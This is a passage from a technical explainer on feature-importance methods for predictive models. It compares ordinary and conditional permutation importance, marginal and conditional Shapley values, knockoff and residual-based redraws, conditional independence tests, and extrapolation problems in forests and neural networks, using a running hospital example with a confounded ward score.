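| x2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| x1 + 0.3·x2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

The scores nearly agree for the second and third predictors but differ sharply for x1 + 0.3·x2. Shuffling changes that predictor's outputs by as much as expected from a weight of 0.3, but its error stays the same.

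*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that permutation importance and output change are equal under squared loss if the predictor is perfect. The formula shows that they are also equal with noisy outcomes, as long as the predictor's errors average zero at every combination of inputs. In the second hospital, whose wards do affect patients, x1 + 0.3·x2 meets this condition, so both scores are 0.18. Moving the model to the first hospital lowers the permutation importance but not the output change, which depends only on the predictor and the feature distribution.

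Measuring output change also doesn't require recorded outcomes, so a tester can do it on new patients without waiting to see how they fare. However, output change cannot distinguish useful reliance from harmful reliance. A tester who has the outcomes can calculate both output change and the rise in error from the same shuffle with almost no extra computation. A large output change with no rise in error, as in the last row, indicates that the predictor uses the feature without gaining accuracy from it in this population.

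### What a changed output proves

If a predictor is deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same output for the same input, one changed output proves functional reliance when the two inputs differ only in the tested feature. As with a non-zero permutation score, the tester needs no significance test. Any shuffle that changes the error must have changed at least one output, so comparing outputs detects every case of reliance that permutation importance detects on the same shuffle, and some that it misses.

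Some predictors can give different outputs for the same input. A language model may sample its words at random, and rounding can cause small differences even in systems meant to be repeatable. The tester should therefore run some unchanged inputs twice to see how much the output varies without any intervention. For predictors with random outputs, Datta and colleagues suggest comparing the whole distribution of outputs before and after the intervention.

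An unchanged output proves much less, because the result applies only to the inputs tried. Datta and colleagues describe a classifier that approves people only if they are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, changing either feature alone doesn't change the output, though the classifier uses both. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined in the census data, replacing any single feature left the classification unchanged. They therefore intervene on sets of features and use Shapley values to divide the influence among the individual features.

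Testing more cases makes a dependence harder to miss. If random replacements would change at least 1% of outputs, the probability that 300 independent trials all leave the output unchanged is at most about 5%. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the mean squared output change over the whole population is zero only if the predictor does not depend on the feature. But the replacements come from the recorded values, so the proof does not cover values outside their range. If a predictor responded to the ward score only above 10, shuffling scores from a standard normal distribution would practically never reveal the dependence.

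The choice of output can also hide reliance. Suppose the hospital's software displays only whether the prediction exceeds 1. Replacing a ward score may move the prediction from 0.4 to 0.7 without changing the display, so a tester should use the prediction itself if it is available.

Averaging changes before measuring their size can also hide a model's reliance on a feature. Shuffling the ward scores leaves the average output of x1 + 0.3·x2 at zero, because the increases and decreases cancel out, even though nearly every patient's prediction changes. The analyst at the moving company could miss changes in the same way, since the number of women approved would stay constant if some women gained approval and equally many lost it. It is safer to measure the size of the change in each case and then average, as the mean squared output change and Datta and colleagues' average influence both do.

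### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers still disagree about whether Shapley values should use marginal or conditional averages. Part of the confusion comes from the popular SHAP software. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined the scores with conditional averages in 2017 but approximated them with marginal ones, because conditional averages are hard to estimate. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averages are the right ones to use, and that approximating the conditional ones more closely would make the scores worse.

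Defenders of conditional averages want the scores to reflect the information that a feature communicates rather than its algebraic role in the model, an earlier description that *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) repeats. In the two-bit example, anyone who learns x2 knows the output. Defenders also object that marginal averages require the predictor's output for combinations of features that may never occur. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that ignoring strong dependence between features leads to misleading conclusions.

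Chen and colleagues accept both kinds of average, for different purposes, and in 2020 they ran an experiment for each. In the one meant for people who want to understand a particular model, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, once with marginal averages and once with conditional averages. Following each ranking, they reset up to ten features, one after another, to their average values and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking.

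This result illustrates the difference but is a weak test. The log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, so resetting a feature to its average changes them by the feature's weight times its distance from the average. This change is also the feature's marginal Shapley value, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to win the comparison. The experiment also changed only the model's inputs, so it did not test the effect of changing a person's actual finances.

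The other experiment covers the case where people care about the data more than the model. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. The Lasso sometimes selects the wrong gene from a correlated group, and conditional values also give credit to the other genes in that group. Marginal values did about as well when Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which already spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

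Spreading credit is reasonable for a biologist who is listing genes for further study and can tolerate some false leads, but it is a serious drawback for someone checking whether a model relies on a confounded feature. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for linear predictors with two correlated features, which makes the problem easy to see in the hospital example. For a patient whose blood value and ward score are both 1, the ward score receives the following credit.

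| Predictor | Marginal Shapley value of x2 | Conditional Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.55 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 + 0.3·x2 | 0.3 | 0.615 |

The marginal values equal the weights. The conditional values are nearly the same for a predictor that ignores the ward score and one that uses only the ward score, and the highest is for a predictor that gives it a weight of just 0.3.

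Rozenfeld traces this to a hidden causal assumption. With two features, the conditional Shapley value is the average of two causal calculations, one that assumes the first feature affects the second and one that assumes the reverse. Neither assumption holds, because a predictor's inputs do not affect each other. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional averaging is fundamentally flawed, while marginal averaging has practical problems caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation. The criticism is convincing if the scores are read as effects on the output, but less so if a biologist uses them only to find informative genes.

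Blöbaum and Minorics, two of the three researchers who made the original argument, later modified their position in a paper with Taufiq. They still hold that intervening is the correct way to fix a feature, but they average only over cases in a region where the data lie.

The dispute continued in 2026. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) endorses a recommendation that every paper name the kind of Shapley value it computes. In a study described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each missing feature separately, which breaks even the correlations among the missing features. This suggests that people can follow explanations based on intervention, though it does not show that the explanations are accurate. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely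 used software use marginal averages by default. The paper accepts that these averages have a sound causal interpretation, but it develops statistical inference for conditional importance because existing packages do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for it.

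## Redrawing a feature given its correlates

Shuffling the ward scores breaks their association with both the outcome and the blood value. To preserve the association with the blood value, a tester can instead give each patient a new ward score that fits the patient's blood value. The resulting rise in average error is the conditional permutation importance. Strobl and colleagues introduced this measure for random forests in 2008, and Fisher and colleagues later defined a version for any predictor, expressed as a ratio. Many researchers prefer the conditional version because it avoids implausible inputs, but it measures something different from ordinary permutation importance.

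In the definition that Ewald and colleagues use, X̃j is a random draw from the distribution of the j-th feature given the other features, made without regard to the outcome. Then

conditional permutation importance of feature j = E[L(Y, f(X̃j, X−j))] − E[L(Y, f(Xj, X−j))].

In the running example, patients with a blood value of 1 have ward scores with mean 0.9 and variance 0.19. Each of these patients gets a new score drawn from that distribution, regardless of their outcome. Across all patients, the redrawn scores still have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the blood value.

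### How testers redraw a feature

The running example comes with a formula for this distribution, but a tester with real data has to estimate it. The simplest way is to group cases with similar values of the correlates and shuffle the feature within each group. This is exact if the correlates have only a few possible values and every combination of those values contains many cases.

With continuous correlates, the measured importance depends on the width of the strata. For the predictor x2, ordinary shuffling gives the ward score an importance of 1.8, and an exact redraw gives 0. Splitting the patients into two strata at the average blood value gives about 0.65, and ten strata of equal size give about 0.07. The importance stays above zero because blood values still vary within a stratum, so shuffling within strata breaks part of their association with the ward score. Narrower strata reduce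 this error but need more data, since a patient who is alone in a stratum keeps the original ward score.

Chamma and colleagues instead regress the feature on its correlates and shuffle the residuals. For a patient with a blood value of 2 and a ward score of 1.5, the regression predicts a ward score of 0.9 · 2 = 1.8, so the residual is −0.3. If the patient receives another patient's residual of 0.4, the new ward score is 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2.

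*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives conditions under which a feature can be redrawn by regressing it on the other features and shuffling the residuals. The feature must equal a function of the other features plus an error independent of them. Normally distributed features meet this condition. Ward scores that varied more among sick patients than among healthy ones would not, because a healthy patient could receive a residual that only a sick patient could have. If the condition holds and the regression becomes accurate as the data grow, the distribution of the redrawn values approaches the feature's true distribution given the other features.

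Knockoffs are synthetic copies of features, made so that swapping any features with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged. A tester can replace a feature with its knockoff. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues argue in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* that the swapping requirement can be stricter than necessary and that results from a single set of knockoffs may be unstable.

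Their own method trains a generative model, which learns to imitate the data. It starts by shuffling every column separately, which produces fake cases with no dependence between features. A random forest then learns to distinguish real cases from fake ones, and its trees divide the data into small groups called leaves. The method then draws more realistic fakes from the leaves and trains another forest, repeating these steps until the forest does no better than guessing. By then, the features should be roughly independent within each leaf. To redraw a ward score for a patient with a blood value of 1, the method picks a leaf, favouring those where such blood values are common, and draws a ward score from it.

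The minimum leaf size has the same effect as the width of the strata. Large leaves miss some of the feature's dependence on its correlates, which moves the score towards ordinary permutation importance. Very small leaves return values close to the original, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Burk and colleagues' R package includes this sampler and a faster one that assumes normally distributed features and cannot handle categorical features.

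### Why every predictor scores zero

If a feature is independent of the outcome given the other features, its conditional permutation importance is zero for every predictor and every loss function. The proof takes two steps. First, the joint distribution of the recorded data can be written as

P(xj, x−j, y) = P(x−j, y) · P(xj | x−j, y) = P(x−j, y) · P(xj | x−j).

The first equality holds for any data. The second holds because the outcome provides no further information about feature j once the other features are known.

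In the redrawn data, each case keeps its outcome and other features, which follow P(x−j, y), and receives a new value of xj from P(xj | x−j). The redrawn data therefore have the joint distribution on the right-hand side, which is also the distribution of the recorded data. The predictor and the loss function are unchanged, so the expected loss is the same.

Ewald and colleagues state the result the other way round, that a non-zero score implies that the feature and the outcome are dependent given the other features. Of the scores they tabulate, this is the only one whose implication requires no assumption about the model or the features.

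The ward score is independent of the outcome given the blood value, so it scores zero for all four predictors.

| Predictor | Error before and after redrawing x2 | Conditional permutation importance | Ordinary permutation importance | Mean squared output change after redrawing x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.095 |
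| x1 + 0.3·x2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.034 |

The predictor in the second row uses only the ward score, yet its error stays the same because the redraw builds each new score from the patient's blood value. The new score is as good a proxy for the blood value as the old one, and its correlation with the outcome is still about 0.86. Individual predictions change, but they move towards the outcome as much as away from it.

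The output change does reveal the reliance. For a linear predictor with weight β2 on the ward score, it is 2 · 0.19 · β2², because a redraw replaces only the 19% of the ward score's variance that the blood value does not explain. Ordinary shuffling replaces all of the variance and gives 2 · β2². As the correlation approaches 1, a redraw replaces less of the variance, so the output change approaches zero even for a predictor that uses only the ward score.

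As with an ordinary shuffle, a tester can calculate both scores from the same redraw. On its own, the error-based score tests a property of the data. An auditor who used it to look for reliance on a proxy would find no reliance even in a model that consists only of the proxy.

Trained models can show the same pattern. Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases in which the outcome was 2·x1 + x3 plus noise. The feature x2 had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.8 with x1. Ordinary shuffling gave x2 an importance of 0.15 in a random forest, compared with 6.67 for x1, so the forest used x2. When they trained a forest in the same way and replaced x2 with a knockoff, x2's importance was 0.004, which was not statistically significant.

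A linear predictor makes it easy to see what a non-zero score requires. Let e be the part of the ward score that the blood value does not predict, x2 − 0.9·x1. Expanding the squared errors before and after the redraw, as for ordinary permutation importance, gives

conditional permutation importance of x2 = 2·β2·Cov(Y, e).

The score is zero if either the predictor's coefficient β2 or the covariance in the data is zero. The covariance is zero in the original hospital. In the second hospital, where the wards do affect patients and the outcome is x1 + 0.3·x2 plus noise, the covariance is 0.3 · 0.19 = 0.057. There, the predictor x2 scores 0.114, the average of the two features scores 0.057, and x1 + 0.3·x2 scores 0.034. The predictor x1 still scores zero because it does not use the ward score, even though the ward score is now informative.

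An influential feature can get a tiny score if it is strongly correlated with another feature. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the outcome is X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus noise, and X4 is a slightly noisy copy of another feature, X3. By this equation, X4 and X5 are both associated with the outcome given all the other features, because X3 does not completely determine X4, although the paper describes X5 as the only such feature. If the noise in X4 has a standard deviation of 0.1, X4's conditional importance for the best predictor is only about 1% of X5's, which is easy to mistake for zero.

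A non-zero conditional importance does not rule out confounding either. The ward score is redundant only because the blood value captures everything about severity that matters for the outcome. Suppose the laboratory instead records the blood value with a random error of variance 0.25. The ward score then helps to correct that error, and the predictor x2 has a conditional importance of 0.36, even though moving a patient to another ward would still have no effect.

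### Conditioning on some of the correlates

A tester can also redraw a feature given only a chosen subset G of the other features. König and colleagues proposed this method in 2021 and called it relative feature importance. It is the same as ordinary permutation importance when G is empty and conditional permutation importance when G contains all the other features.

Blesch and colleagues applied it to hourly bicycle rentals. They trained a random forest on two-thirds of 8,645 records and tested it on the rest, repeating this 50 times. Redrawing temperature given only the season greatly reduced its importance compared with an ordinary shuffle, and adding the hour of the day to the subset reduced it further. Redrawing temperature given only whether the day was a working day increased its importance, probably because the two features interact. An analyst who suspects that season confounds temperature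 can measure how much the score falls when the redraw accounts for season, without conditioning on everything else.

Conditioning on every other variable can cause a problem, because if a feature and the outcome both affect a third variable, conditioning on that variable can make them dependent even if they were independent. For example, if ward and illness both affected the length of a hospital stay, they would become associated among patients with stays of the same length. Leaving length of stay out of the conditioning set G avoids this.

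A non-zero relative importance is harder to interpret than a non-zero conditional importance. The redraw breaks the feature's association with the features left out of G, the set it is conditioned on, and this alone can raise the error. Ewald and colleagues show that a non-zero score implies that the feature and the outcome are dependent given G if the feature is independent of the omitted features given both G and the outcome, but testers can rarely verify this condition.

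### The link with refitting

Conditional importance is most useful for learning what a feature adds to the available data. For squared loss and the best possible predictor, m(x) = E[Y | X = x], it equals twice the rise in error from leaving the feature out and refitting.

The errors of m average zero at every combination of features, so, as with an ordinary shuffle, the rise in error equals the mean squared output change, E[(m(X) − m(X̃))²], where X̃ is the case with feature j redrawn. Given the other features, m(X) and m(X̃) are two independent draws from the same distribution. The mean squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, so

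conditional permutation importance of feature j = 2 · E[Var(m(X) | X−j)].

Without feature j, the best prediction is the average of m(X) given the other features. Its additional error is the variance of m(X) around that average, which is the same expression without the factor of 2. Researchers in sensitivity analysis call this quantity the total Sobol index. Refitting without a feature is called leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO.

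In the second hospital, the best predictor is x1 + 0.3·x2, with an error of 0.1. Without the ward score, the best predictor is 1.27·x1, with an error of 0.1171. The error rises by 0.0171, which is half the conditional importance of 0.0342.

The factor of 2 arises because a redraw both removes information and supplies a specific wrong value, which adds random error to the prediction. Averaging the predictions over several redraws reduces this error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that with n redraws per case, the score approaches (1 + 1/n) times the total Sobol index, so one redraw gives twice the index and 100 give 1.01 times. Their result corrects a theorem by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, who had claimed that conditional importance and refitting give the same number.

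*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) gives the formula for the index used here. A later comparison of methods by Reyero Lobo and colleagues starts from the variance of Y given the other features, which equals the index only if the outcomes contain no noise. In the second hospital, that variance is 0.1171, while the index is 0.0171.

They use the equivalence to argue that the usual division between methods that redraw features and methods that refit models is misleading, because both can estimate the same quantity. The equivalence holds only near the best predictor. In the original hospital, the predictor x2 has a conditional importance of 0, but refitting on the blood value alone would reduce the error from 0.30 to 0.10, a score of −0.20.

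Du and colleagues note that measures of this kind treat shared information as redundant, which suits someone choosing which features to collect or keep. They add that someone interpreting a model may instead want to know which of several correlated inputs carry its predictive signal, for example to diagnose proxy behaviour.

### Two chances to find a redundant feature

Conditional importance has another advantage over refitting, called double robustness. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the estimated score of a redundant feature approaches zero if either the redraw follows the correct distribution or the predictor learns to ignore the feature, even if the other condition fails.

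The hospital example shows how the two errors combine. Suppose the model has the earlier fitted weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the regression for the redraw estimates a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.9. The ward score's conditional importance is then 0.0004, compared with 0.018 from an ordinary shuffle. The conditional importance contains the product of the slope's error and the ward score's weight, so it is small when both are small and zero when either is zero.

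Refitting compares two separately trained models, whose errors may not cancel. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, for linear models with normally distributed features, the bias for a redundant feature shrinks in proportion to 1/n with refitting but 1/n² with redrawing, where n is the number of training cases.

A harder test used 50 correlated features and an outcome that depended on interactions among five of them. A complex ensemble of models predicted the outcome, while a simple Lasso regression predicted each feature from the others. Redrawing showed no bias for redundant features and did about as well as refitting for an important one, without retraining the ensemble for every feature. Redrawing is attractive when features have a simpler relationship with each other than with the outcome, or when data without recorded outcomes are plentiful.

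### Tests of conditional independence

The zero-score result also provides a way to test whether a feature is independent of the outcome given the others. The conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats the recorded column as one more random draw. With a fixed predictor and held-out data, a version that Tansey and colleagues developed, it works as follows:

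1. Calculate the predictor's error on the recorded data.
2. Redraw the feature for all cases and calculate the error again. Repeat this K times.
3. Count the redraws whose error is no higher than the original, add 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

If the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome, nothing distinguishes the recorded column from the redrawn ones, so its error is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. With 99 redraws, the recorded column has at most a 1% chance of having the lowest error. This holds for any sample size and any predictor, provided the redraws come from the correct distribution. In the original hospital, the test would therefore reject conditional independence at the 5% level in at most 5% of samples, even with the predictor x2.

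In 2021, Watson and Wright proposed the conditional predictive impact, a test that needs less computation. It calculates how much replacing the feature increases the loss for each case, then tests whether the average increase is above zero, for example with a paired t-test. In the second hospital, with the predictor x1 + 0.3·x2 and 1,000 held-out patients, the average increase would be about 0.034 with a standard error of 0.004, which is clear evidence that the ward score adds information.

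Blesch and colleagues checked this kind of test with their generative model. They simulated 10,000 data sets, each with 1,000 cases and ten correlated features, and trained linear models, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks. With a minimum leaf size of 20, the test flagged irrelevant features about 5% of the time, as intended. Its power rose to 100% as the effects grew, except for linear models when the effects were nonlinear. The test was slightly conservative with smaller leaves and flagged slightly too many irrelevant features with larger ones.

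Another simulation, with two categorical and two continuous features, compared the generative sampler with two kinds of knockoff. Knockoffs that treated the categories as normally distributed numbers detected the relevant categorical feature only in very large samples. The sampler and knockoffs designed for mixed data both detected it with much smaller samples. Averaging over 20 redraws instead of using just one improved power and kept the false-positive rate steadier in small samples.

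The t-test assumes that the average loss difference is approximately normal, which is not true when the predictor has learned to ignore a redundant feature. Significance tests for ordinary permutation scores have the same problem. Reyero Lobo and colleagues compensate by widening the confidence interval slightly. In simulations with 100 correlated features, a quarter of them relevant, their corrected test with one redraw kept false positives at the 5% level and had more power than the refitting methods they compared it with.

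Failing to reject is weaker evidence, because the predictor may not have learned to use an informative feature, as with the predictor x1 in the second hospital. Ewald and colleagues show that a zero score establishes conditional independence if the predictor is the best possible one for cross-entropy loss, but nobody can be certain of having such a predictor.

### Can an ordinary shuffle test conditional independence?

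Whether this more elaborate method is necessary depends on whether ordinary permutation importance is suited to questions about conditional independence. As mentioned earlier, Ewald and colleagues think it isn't, while Reyero Lobo and colleagues, in their comparison of methods, think it is, provided it is defined for the best predictor.

Their proof resembles the one for refitting. Suppose the outcome is m(X) plus noise that is independent of the features. The ordinary permutation importance of a feature for the best predictor, m, is then the mean squared change in m's output when the feature is shuffled. This is zero only if m does not depend on the feature, which under the same assumption happens exactly when the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome given the other features. A good predictor does not use redundant features, so shuffling them has no effect.

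They also criticise the conditions under which Ewald and colleagues infer from a zero score that a feature is unrelated to the outcome. These require the feature to be independent of the other features, both overall and given the outcome. If it is also independent of the outcome, it must be independent of the outcome and the other features jointly, and therefore independent of the outcome given the other features. A zero score under these conditions supports both conclusions, so it does not establish whether the method measures unconditional or conditional independence from the outcome.

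The predictor x2 in the original hospital shows how the two positions differ. Under this predictor, the ward score has an ordinary permutation importance of 1.8, although it is conditionally independent of the outcome. As Ewald and colleagues warn, it would be wrong to take that importance as evidence of conditional dependence. The result does not contradict the theorem of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, which does not apply here because the best predictor is x1, with an error of 0.10 against 0.30 for x2.

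An importance of 1.8 correctly suggests that the ward score is associated with the outcome, but does not guarantee it. The condition that Ewald and colleagues require for that conclusion fails here, because the ward score and the blood value remain correlated among patients with the same outcome. The best predictor gives the ward score an importance of zero, and interpreting that as a lack of association would be wrong. The interpretation of Reyero Lobo and colleagues is correct for that predictor.

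The disagreement is therefore largely about what the score should describe. Burk and colleagues distinguish importance to a fitted model from importance in the process that generated the data, which they define through the best predictor. A scientist may reasonably treat a trained model as an estimate of that predictor. How much the distinction matters in practice depends on how close the trained model comes to the best predictor.

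Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested this in eight simulated settings with about a dozen standard kinds of model and, in some settings, more sophisticated ones. Redundant features generally received negligible importance, even with correlations of 0.9. In some strongly correlated settings, they received small positive scores with neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, though these were much lower than the scores of relevant features. The researchers also added an artificial redundant feature to the bicycle data. It had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the original features, and its ordinary permutation importance was again close to zero.

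These results support using ordinary shuffling as a rough screen when the models are accurate. Exceptions remain, such as the earlier simulation by Ewald and colleagues, in which two nearly identical features received importance although neither was related to the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues attribute this to poor estimation caused by the near-duplication, and point out that their theory excludes features that are exact functions of others. But the copies in that simulation were not quite exact, and the model still used them after training on 7,000 cases.

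A hospital could also easily end up with the predictor x2, for instance if it had no blood values when it trained the model. Ordinary shuffling would then detect the reliance, but conditional permutation importance would not. An auditor who redraws the ward scores anyway, to keep the inputs realistic, has to compare the model's outputs as well as its errors.

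## Predictions for feature combinations that do not occur

Researchers developed conditional redraws largely because an ordinary shuffle produces inputs unlike those in the predictor's training data. In the hospital example, about one in a thousand patients in the top tenth for blood value has a below-average ward score, and a shuffle raises that share to half.

Some shuffled records are impossible, not just rare. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a data set records sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from astronomy, where the density of an image is calculated from its brightness, width and length. Shuffling the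 density produces records in which it no longer matches the other three features.

A predictor returns an output even for feature combinations that do not occur. Training reduces a predictor's errors on recorded cases, so where there are no cases, the output depends on the predictor's architecture. A linear model continues in a straight line. A decision tree returns an average of outcomes from recorded cases with other feature combinations. A neural network's output may vary widely, depending partly on its random initial weights. As Taufiq and colleagues note, a model can behave differently on implausible inputs than on real ones, so tests that use such inputs can mislead.

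### How forests and networks fill the empty corners

Hooker and Mentch study the effect in a small example. Two features, x1 and x2, range from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome is x1 plus a little noise, so x2 does not affect it. They trained random forests on 200 cases and repeated this 100 times.

Each tree divides the possible inputs into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each leaf. Here the training cases lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A point in an empty corner, such as (0.1, 0.9), still falls in a leaf that contains training cases. That leaf may extend down to cases where both features are low, or across to cases where both are high.

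Suppose a case has the value 0.1 for both features, and a shuffle changes x2 to 0.9. A tree whose leaf reaches down predicts about 0.1, which is correct because only x1 matters. A tree whose leaf reaches across averages training cases in which both features are near 0.9, so it predicts about 0.9. If half the trees are of each kind, the forest predicts 0.5, and x2 looks important. Trees of the second kind are common because a forest considers only a random selection of features at each split, and x2 is often the best one available.

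Near the data, the forests' predictions came close to the true pattern, which depends on x1 alone. In the corners with no data, they varied with both features.

Neural networks had a different problem. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks with 20 hidden units each on data from the same example, their predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the data. Squared error increases with deviations in either direction, so this variation raises the importance score of x2 even if the deviations cancel out across networks.

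### A simulation with a known formula

To see whether this changes the ranking of features, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features:

Y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise.

Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent, except in one version where x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9. On each data set of 2,000 cases, they trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear model, then ranked the features by permutation importance. They averaged the results over 50 data sets.

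With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly, with x1 to x5 tied. When x1 and x2 were correlated, forests and neural networks ranked them above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x1 and x2 above x9 too, although x9 has a larger coefficient. The linear models kept the correct order. Shuffling the inputs of the true formula would also give the correct order, so the errors require both correlated features and a flexible model.

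Ranks can exaggerate small differences, since a slight increase in the score of x1 is enough to break its tie with x3, x4 and x5. To overtake x9, the score of x1 would have to be 44% too high, because importance grows with the square of the coefficient.

Extrapolation only partly explains the results for the forests. Hooker and Mentch note that when x1 and x2 rise and fall together, their combined effect on the outcome is stronger, so the trees split on them more often. The forest then follows these features more closely near the data as well as in the corners.

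In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and varied both the correlation and the number of cases, from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, any correlation caused x1 and x2 to rank above features with larger coefficients. Larger samples eliminated this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In the strong case, the average rank of x1 and x2, counting up from the least important feature, never fell below 5, when it should have been 4.

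### The same test with restricted redraws

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test, again with 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions. With independent features, the scores from all three kinds of model matched the exact values. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling gave them higher scores in the forests, but in the linear models and neural networks their scores stayed close to 0.1667, the exact value for independent features. The test therefore did not reproduce the inflation that Hooker and Mentch had found in neural networks. The two teams used different software to train their networks, which may explain the difference.

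Borgonovo and colleagues nevertheless count all three models' scores as wrong. Their standard is the conditional importance of x1 in the true formula, which the correlation lowers from 0.1667 to 0.0332. By this standard, the linear model's score is five times too high. The gap arises because the conditional score excludes information that x1 shares with x2. It cannot be an extrapolation error, because a linear model with the right coefficients extrapolates this formula perfectly. Only the forests' excess over 0.1667 could come from extrapolation.

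They then restricted the redraws. Their main method converts each feature to a normal distribution, shuffles the part that the other features do not predict, and converts the result back. Without the conversion, some redrawn values fell outside the range of the data. With it, the linear models and neural networks came close to the conditional standard, while the forests varied more. The method has a proven guarantee if the features are jointly normal after conversion. The simulated features were generated to have this property, but real features may not have it.

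The damage depends on the model's architecture, as a test on real data shows. Borgonovo and colleagues trained models to predict house values from the Boston Housing data (506 entries, 13 features). One was a linear regression that also included the product of every pair of features. It predicted held-out cases well, with an R² of about 0.92. Yet shuffling ZN, a zoning feature, gave an importance of about 220. The variance of house values is only 84, so with ZN shuffled, the model predicted far worse than if it had given every house the average value. With restricted redraws, the importance of ZN fell to about 0.72.

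Shapley values for the same regression had similar problems. For one house worth $8,800, the calculation included a prediction of about minus $1 million.

The random forest, which did worst in the ten-feature test, was the least affected on the housing data. A forest averages recorded outcomes, so unlike a model that uses products of features, it can't predict a value outside the range of those outcomes. This limits its extrapolation errors but also makes them harder to notice, because every prediction looks reasonable.

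### Measuring how far a forest extrapolates

Foote and Krizanc designed TRIP to detect this problem in forests. For each shuffled case, it finds the training cases that share a leaf with it in each tree and calculates their average distance from it. A large average distance means the forest is predicting from training cases unlike the input.

Even a real case is some distance from its neighbours, so the test needs a baseline. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers. Shuffling a feature that is independent of all the others creates another plausible case, so it should produce the same average distance as shuffling the random column. For each case, TRIP compares the two distances. It then randomly swaps them within cases many times and counts how often the swapped data give a difference as extreme as the original. A small p-value indicates that shuffling the feature makes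 the forest extrapolate.

Foote and Krizanc tried this on simulated data with 500 cases and eight equally weighted features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. The p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also worked when the pair were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but depend on each other completely.

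The consequences were worse when most features were correlated. In a simulation with two groups of three correlated features and two independent features, ordinary shuffling ranked the independent features last, while conditional importance ranked them first. When one group had a correlation of 0.25, that group's p-values were mostly between about 0.3 and 0.75, and its scores were barely inflated.

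Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the correct answer throughout. This weakens their evidence, because a correlated feature would have a lower conditional score even if the forest extrapolated perfectly. A small p-value shows that the shuffled cases are far from the training cases behind their predictions, but not that the predictions are wrong.

TRIP also fails when there are many features, because all distances become similar. To use it on 630 genes, Foote and Krizanc combined them into seven components, so the importance scores describe the components and not individual genes.

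### Small steps instead of shuffles

Accumulated local effects avoid large jumps by changing the feature only slightly. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, turn this idea into an importance score. For the ward score, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Divide the patients into groups with similar ward scores.
2. For each patient, calculate the output with the ward score at the top of the group's range and again at the bottom, leaving the blood value unchanged. Subtract the second output from the first.
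3. Average these differences within each group.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest group to the highest, which gives a curve showing how the output changes with the ward score.
5. Calculate the variance of the curve's values across all patients.

If a patient has a high blood value and a high ward score, the method replaces the ward score only with another high one, so the inputs stay close to real ones. For a linear predictor with weight β2 on the ward score, the curve is a straight line with slope β2 and the importance is β2². The importance is 1 for the predictor x2, 0.09 for x1 + 0.3·x2 and 0 for x1, regardless of the correlation between x1 and x2. The method therefore detects reliance on a proxy, which the error-based conditional score does not.

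Averaging within groups can hide interactions, because an increase for some patients cancels a decrease for others. Zhu and Apley's fuller versions keep the individual differences separate and join them into many curves. One version exaggerates importance when a model's output is jagged, as a forest's often is, so they recommend another that joins differences from similar cases.

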